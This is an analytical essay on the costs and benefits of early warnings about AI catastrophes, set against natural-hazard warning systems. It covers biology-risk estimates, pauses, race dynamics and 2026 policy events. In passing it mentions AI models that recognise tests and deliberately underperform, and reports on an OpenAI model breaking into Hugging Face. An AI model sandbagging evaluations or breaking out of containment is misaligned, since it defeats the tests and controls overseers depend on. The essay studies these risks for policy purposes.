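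Game theory gives another reason to doubt that warnings will be acted on. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hurts both sides equally. Suppose winning is worth V, losing is worth S, and a catastrophe with probability p would reduce each side's payoff by D. The winner can expect V − p × D and the loser S − p × D, so the advantage of winning is V − S, whatever the size of D. Tan concludes that accidents short of an existential catastrophe will not deter the racers, because they leave the prize intact. Tan proposes instead to make developers liable for unsafe deployment or have them share the winnings.

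D cancels out only if p is the same whoever wins. If one side can lower p by going slowly, or by persuading the other to stop, D matters again. Tan himself cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the cost of a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first, although their players choose before the race starts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. An accident that convinced both sides that p was high, and that slowing down would reduce it, could therefore change what they do.

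Forecasters do not seem to think governments will wait for a major accident before acting. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Experts put the chance that such an event, if it occurs, comes by 2031 at one in four, which implies a roughly 15 percent chance of one by 2031. But the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, rising to 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034.

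Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview and to powers the EU gained in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought that companies' voluntary restraint would replace regulation, and that governments usually regulate how a product is used rather than whether a company may publish it.

### What governments did in 2026

The events of 2026 do not clearly support either side. The US government took its most forceful step in response to a possible danger rather than actual harm, a month before the July accident became public.

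| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | US Commerce Department restricts foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June | Executive order sets up voluntary government access to models before release |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI disclose the break-in |
| 29 September | Companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |

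The June directive required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The directive did not count as a restriction in the Institute's forecasts because Anthropic had already released the models. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

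Members of Congress renewed their calls for regulation after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* urged policymakers to treat the break-in as "a clear warning shot". It also cited media reports that someone had warned OpenAI beforehand that its training methods could lead to such incidents. Clark relayed a claim that OpenAI then kept training the same model, but he had no inside knowledge and asked the company to explain what it had done.

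By early August the White House had made its reviews of unreleased models more formal. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* says that much of the process remained secret and that it excluded models anyone can download. The reviews had begun before the accident, so the accident cannot fully explain them.

In September, several labs asked for help slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is the reasoning in the ICML model, applied to countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such an arms race could end with humanity losing control of AI altogether.

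The Accord signed at the end of that month is voluntary. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could make warnings more credible by checking whether a lab is hiding or exaggerating its results. But the Accord does not limit how fast labs develop AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that such an agreement does not slow the race in his model, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. With illustrative numbers, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months. A common limit on the share of resources they put into research would extend that period to 69 months. The extra four years would be worth far more than most of the lead times in the AI cases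 so far, if countries outside the agreement also kept to the limit.

### The cost of acting on weak evidence

The June directive, which followed concerns about a possible jailbreak, also shows why people worry about acting too readily. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, according to Free Press Journal's *US Orders Anthropic To Restrict Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Customers abroad lost access for more than two weeks, and some European lawmakers called the American power to cut them off a "kill switch". If that leads Europe to rely more on its own models, the United States will have less influence over how developers respond to the next warning.

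It is hard to say whether this was a false alarm. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The government may have overreacted to a small flaw, or it may have used a brief restriction to get lasting precautions. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

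False alarms can also make people less likely to trust later warnings. Tornado warnings probably lose some of their effect this way, even though people don't suspect forecasters of ulterior motives. An AI company that warns of disaster while selling the product starts with less trust. If it persuades others to halt and nothing happens, they may treat its next warning as a sales pitch or a trick.

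Some responses to a warning are justified before the danger is certain. Reporting a test result takes so little effort that it is worthwhile at a far lower probability of danger than a halt. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. This request falls between reporting and halting, because building that capacity is much less disruptive than slowing the research immediately.

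In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they delay preparing to do so, and that preserving this ability would cost relatively little today. A government that waits for stronger evidence may no longer be able to act when that evidence arrives.

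## What the cases share, where AI differs, and an estimate

Researchers have measured or modelled what warnings save in storms, earthquakes and epidemics. For AI, they have dates and counts but no measured savings, so any estimate has to combine experts' guesses about the danger with lessons from the other hazards.

| Case | Lead time | Saving | Cost of a false alarm | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
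| Hurricanes (US) | 1–3 days | About $2 billion per storm from more accurate forecasts | About $36 million of federal protective work per county | Forecasts that put the wind speed too low |
| Tornadoes (US) | Usually 15 minutes or less | About 19 lives a year | Under an hour of sheltering | People who wait to see the danger or have no safe building |
| Tsunamis (Hawaii, Indian Ocean) | Minutes to several hours | About $68 million per unneeded evacuation avoided | Roughly $120 million in Honolulu | No contacts in 2004, vague instructions in 2025 |
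| Earthquakes (California) | Seconds | Over 50 lives in 30 years (predicted) | Half a minute under a desk, or over $250 million to shut down a reactor | Places too close to the epicentre |
| Covid-19 (England) | Weeks | 23,000 lives for acting a week earlier (disputed) | Weeks of restrictions | Time officials spent deciding |
| AI and biology | 3–5 months | Unknown | Blocked research, amount unknown | Tests that reveal little about practical danger, and models outside the safeguards |
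| AI and hacking | 9 weeks | Over 10,000 serious flaws found, harm prevented unknown | Time spent checking reports | Too few people to check and patch flaws |
| AI and cryptography | Not public | Unknown | Confusion and needless haste | No guidance on what to replace first |

The savings are not directly comparable. The hurricane figure compares good forecasts with slightly worse ones, the tornado figure compares warnings with none, and the Covid-19 figure compares acting in one week with acting in the next.

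The cases still share some patterns. Extra notice is valuable only while people have useful things left to do. A family with a basement can use a minute or two, and software maintainers can use many months. Cheap responses are worthwhile even when most alerts are false, as the cost-reduction formula for earthquakes showed, but expensive ones need stronger evidence. Many warnings failed after someone had detected the danger, as happened around the Indian Ocean in 2004 and in Britain in early 2020. Warnings also account for only part of what protective action saves, because some people would have acted anyway.

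### An estimate for biology

Biological misuse is the AI danger with the most usable numbers, because experts have estimated the risk both with and without safeguards. In the 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.5 percent if AI matched top virologists, and at 0.4 percent with strong precautions.

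The difference is 1.1 percentage points, which comes to at least 1,100 expected deaths over a year. At $10 million per death, a year of the safeguards is worth $11 billion. A warning that brings them forward by one month is worth only a twelfth of that, about $917 million.

Even that assumes the warning is right and that people act on it. If there is a 50 percent chance that the danger is as real as the experts thought, and a 60 percent chance that developers and governments respond, the combined chance is 30 percent and the expected saving from the warning is about $275 million.

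Both percentages are guesses, and the calculation needs several other assumptions:

- The two risk figures come from different scenarios. The 0.4 percent belongs with a starting figure of 1.25 percent, so using 1.5 percent exaggerates the benefit.
- Each epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people. The survey set that number as a minimum, and Covid-19 killed more than 7 million.
- The safeguards are as strong as the experts assumed and take full effect immediately.
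- The same safeguards would have arrived a month later without the warning.
- Every life in the world counts at the US figure, and economic damage counts for nothing.

The third assumption is probably the most generous. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against catastrophic harms from AI as uncertain. If the safeguards people adopt achieve only a fifth of the expected reduction, the saving falls from $275 million to $55 million.

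### Subtracting the cost of acting

A developer that responds to a warning pays for safeguards whether or not the warning is right. If it is right, the extra cost covers only the month gained, since the developer would have paid for the later months anyway. If it is false, the cost continues until someone shows that the safeguards are unnecessary. The value of one warning is therefore

**V = a × [p × g × B − (p × g + (1 − p) × n) × C]**

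where a is the chance that people act, p the chance that the warning is right, g the number of months gained, B the saving per month, n the length of a false alarm in months and C the monthly cost of the safeguards.

Nobody has published a figure for C, so this estimate uses an invented one of $20 million a month, which might cover computing, staff and the value of the help that legitimate biologists lose. It uses eight months for n, about how long the 2025 laboratory trial took to produce results. The expected cost is then 0.6 × (0.5 + 4) × $20 million, or $54 million, nearly nine-tenths of it from false alarms. The net value is about $221 million.

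| Assumption changed | Expected saving | Cost, false alarms included | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $275 million | $54 million | $221 million |
| Safeguards cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% | $213 million | $54 million | $159 million |
| Safeguards cut the risk by only 0.1 points | $25 million | $54 million | −$29 million |
| Each life counts as $5 million | $138 million | $54 million | $84 million |
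| Warning gains one week | $69 million | $50 million | $19 million |
| Warning gains three months | $825 million | $66 million | $759 million |
| 20% chance that people act | $92 million | $18 million | $74 million |
| 10% chance that the warning is right | $55 million | $88 million | −$33 million |

The last two rows show why the two parts of the 30 percent are worth separating. If fewer people act, the saving and the cost shrink together and the warning keeps some value. If the warning is less likely to be right, the saving shrinks while the cost of false alarms grows, so V can become negative.

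The laboratory trial is a reason to put p below 50 percent for the models of 2025. Forecasters who had seen its results put the total yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.2 percent, using a slightly broader definition. If their estimate is closer to the truth, safeguards could hardly cut the risk by 1.1 points, and the row with a cut of 0.1 points is more realistic. The warning would then cost more than it is worth unless such an epidemic killed more than about 220,000 people on average.

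That is quite possible, because the worst epidemics kill far more people than the typical one. If every epidemic killed 7 million people, the $275 million would become $19 billion. The average depends mostly on how likely the very worst cases are, and the survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths gives no information about that.

The value of the warning also depends on C. In the first row, the warning pays for itself as long as the safeguards cost less than about $100 million a month. Developers could narrow the estimate considerably by publishing how many legitimate requests their filters block.

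### A cheap response and an expensive one

Besides adding safeguards, a developer could run more tests, which costs relatively little, or stop releasing more capable models for a long time, which costs a great deal. The rule of acting when the probability exceeds 1/r gives very different alert thresholds for these two responses.

The cheap response is a further round of tests, assumed to cost $10 million and to bring the safeguards forward by a month if the danger is real. The expensive one is a six-month pause by all the leading developers, assumed to remove the whole 1.1-point risk while it lasts. The pause would be less useful if people could misuse models that are already public.

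The cost of a pause is hard to estimate. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders think the race for dominance may be impossible to reconcile with safety, and its headline puts $7 trillion "on the line". If a pause delayed $7 trillion of commercial value by six months, it would cost about $170 billion at an interest rate of 5 percent a year. This rough figure leaves out what users would lose, and the leading developers would lose much more if a pause let others take over the market.

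| Response | Deaths in an epidemic | Cost | Loss prevented if the danger is real | r | Act when the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | 100,000 | $10 million | $917 million | 92 | 1.1% |
| Six-month pause | 100,000 | $170 billion | $5.5 billion | 0.03 | Never |
| Extra testing | 7 million | $10 million | $64 billion | 6,400 | 0.02% |
| Six-month pause | 7 million | $170 billion | $385 billion | 2.3 | 44% |

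For the smaller epidemic, the pause costs 31 times what it saves, even if the danger is certain. For an epidemic as deadly as Covid-19, the pause becomes worthwhile when the chance of danger reaches 44 percent, and further testing when it reaches about one in 6,400. A developer that used the same alert threshold for both responses would either pause far too readily or test far too late.

Testing first also helps in deciding whether to pause, just as the next hurricane forecast helps a small town decide whether to evacuate. Waiting for the results is riskier if the tests take eight months and the capability reaches the public in three.

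Several policy proposals focus on cheap responses. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* starts with transparency, because much of the best information about AI research stays inside companies. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for the US government from exercises about AI and biological threats, and suggests monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and improving biological surveillance. Better surveillance would also detect natural epidemics, so the money would not be wasted if the AI warning proved false.

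*Radical Optionality* goes further and argues that virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds even marginally "will be cost-justified". That does not hold for the pause in the table's second row. The claim is much more plausible for the measures the proposal lists, such as reporting requirements, secure disclosure channels and whistleblower protection.

Some responses fall between testing and pausing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who gets an AI lab to move computing power into safety research. The lab can take that power from customers, who then get less service, or from research on more capable models, which delays those models. In a version of Gan's model where going at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, taking the computing power from customers and doing the safety work early lowers the chance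 to 14 percent. Where the chance starts at 75 percent, it falls to 51 percent.

The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better. If that is right, a lab could get most of the available safety benefit without delaying anything. But the starting probabilities are inputs to the model, and the result depends on early safety research being effective. A lab that did not know how to make its models safe might still need the extra time it would get by slowing capability research.

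### What society should spend to avoid extinction

None of these calculations includes the possibility that AI kills everyone. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, works out how much society should spend to make that less likely, counting only the benefits to people alive today.

In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. After a period of about ten years, there is a single chance, δ, that everyone dies, and more spending makes δ smaller. The person should keep spending until the next dollar buys a reduction in risk worth exactly one dollar of consumption. This gives

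**s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v**

Here s is the share of income to spend, and η is the percentage by which δ falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. At $10 million per life and $56,000 of consumption a year, v is about 180. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value for η and 1 percent for δ, so the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

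He then solves a fuller version. Its main case assumes a 1 percent risk, of which spending can remove at most half, and that spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the average is 8.1 percent. In a third of the simulations it is best to spend nothing, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In the main case, the best amount drops to zero if spending is only a fifth as effective or if the risk is 0.1 percent.

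For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when faced with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1 percent probability justifies actions that are "economically large and meaningful".

However, the large percentages do not fit Jones's own figures. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. In the main case, spending all of it would cut each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. The spending would therefore cost more than three times its benefit. The equations in his March 2025 draft appear to include ten years of spending in the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption in the cost.

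Counting all ten years of lost consumption, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. The simpler estimate of 1.8 percent still holds, but as a single payment of about $1,000 per person instead of a yearly one. Spread over ten years, that is about $100 a year. Jones still concludes in the published chapter's abstract that most scenarios justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year.

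His starting point is sound whatever the right percentage is. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, so a programme that costs $100 per person pays for itself if it cuts the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. The first $100 might also do far more good than the next $10,000, and then some spending would be worthwhile even where the model's optimal spending is zero.

The calculation gives an upper limit for the value of a warning, because hearing about a risk can't be worth more than removing it. A warning can be worth much less. Suppose the $100 programme would cut the chance of extinction by two in 100,000, which is worth $200 to each person, for a net gain of $100. A test that persuades a government to start the programme is worth up to $100 per person if the government would otherwise never have started it. The test is worth nothing if the government would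 start the programme anyway, or would refuse whatever the result.

### What would have to be true

Jones needs an estimate of the risk. Break-even analysis avoids this need by calculating how much good a measure would have to do to cover its cost. RAND describes a 2025 report by Jackson and David Frelinger in these terms, as a study of what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks to justify the costs. Jackson writes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that they used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as models for AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more.

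The calculation is a single division:

**required fall in the yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ loss from the event**

To break even, a programme that costs $50 million a year has to prevent five $10 million accidents every year, or cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.5 percentage points. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, a loss of $1 trillion, it needs to cut the yearly chance by only 0.005 percentage points. People who disagree about how likely the epidemic is can still discuss whether the programme could plausibly achieve that reduction.

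The method's weakness is that almost any programme passes if the imagined loss is large enough. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and the $50 million programme would break even if it cut the probability of that loss by less than one in a billion. Nobody can tell whether a programme has lowered the probability that much or slightly raised it.

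Break-even analysis sets a minimum for what mitigation must achieve, but it doesn't measure how much of that mitigation would have happened without a warning. A warning also has a break-even point, measured in time. In the biology estimate, a warning has to bring safeguards forward by about five days to offset its false alarms. If the tests behind it cost $50 million, the minimum rises to about 11 days.

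Insurers could help to estimate the losses. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government already requires them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a bomb in a shipping container that destroys an industrial port. He proposes a similar exercise for severe AI risks. This would improve the estimate of L in the formula for a warning's value, but would help much less with q, the yearly chance of the event. The insurers might also notice dangers that AI researchers had missed.

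### Where the comparison with natural hazards fails

The formula is for a danger that exists independently of the people who forecast it. This is nearly true of a hurricane, but AI differs in ways that change almost every term in the formula.

Storms recur, so forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with what happened, but no such record exists for an unprecedented AI disaster. The lack of a record makes q more uncertain, though not clearly higher or lower. It probably lowers h, the share of events for which a warning comes in time, because developers cannot check which tests would have caught past disasters. It may also lower s(T), the share of the loss that people avert, because nobody has practised the response.

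Smaller AI accidents may supply some of the missing experience. Jackson expects them to become a normal part of life as companies add AI to complicated systems whose failures can interact in unforeseen ways. A long list of accidents costing a few million dollars each would help companies prepare for similar accidents, but it would be poor evidence about a deliberate epidemic.

A second difference is that the organisations that run the tests often build the models they test. This can help because a developer can hold back a model until the safeguards are ready, which lengthens T and raises s(T). It can also decide not to build the model, which lowers q as long as nobody else builds it.

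But a developer, unlike a weather forecaster, has reasons to avoid bad news. If it sets the alert threshold too high or tests too little, h falls. The number of alerts, k, also falls, so the warning system looks more accurate than it is. Outsiders may doubt the warnings the developer does issue, which lowers a, the chance that people act. Independent testers would reduce these problems if developers let them see enough. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly lowers h further, a problem that radar operators don't face.

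An AI warning can make the danger worse, because rivals and criminals learn from it that the dangerous capability is possible. Rivals may then speed up, which shortens T and may raise q. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND model of the race, incentives favour faster development until the participants can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. A warning may therefore slow the race if every developer sees and believes it, but may accelerate the race if only some believe it.

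Warnings also affect epidemics, but usually for the better, because frightened people stay at home. The original formula leaves out such effects because it uses the same q with and without the warning. If a warning adds to the risk, one has to subtract the expected harm separately. Suppose that publicity about AI and biological weapons raised the yearly risk of an epidemic by 0.01 percentage points. The ten additional expected deaths a year, valued at $100 million, would cancel the warning's $221 million net value in a little over two years. If the announcement instead helped a careless rival reach the same capability a month sooner, it could cancel the month gained by the warning. This is a reason to tell defenders privately first, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in cryptography, though private warnings reach fewer of the people who need to act.

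Finally, people can see whether a storm came, but they may see nothing when safeguards stop someone from starting an epidemic, so a successful warning can look the same as a false alarm. People may then be less willing to act on the next warning, which lowers a. A false alarm can also last longer than the eight months assumed in the biology estimate. If the filters stayed in place for nearly four years, their cost would cancel the value of the warning.
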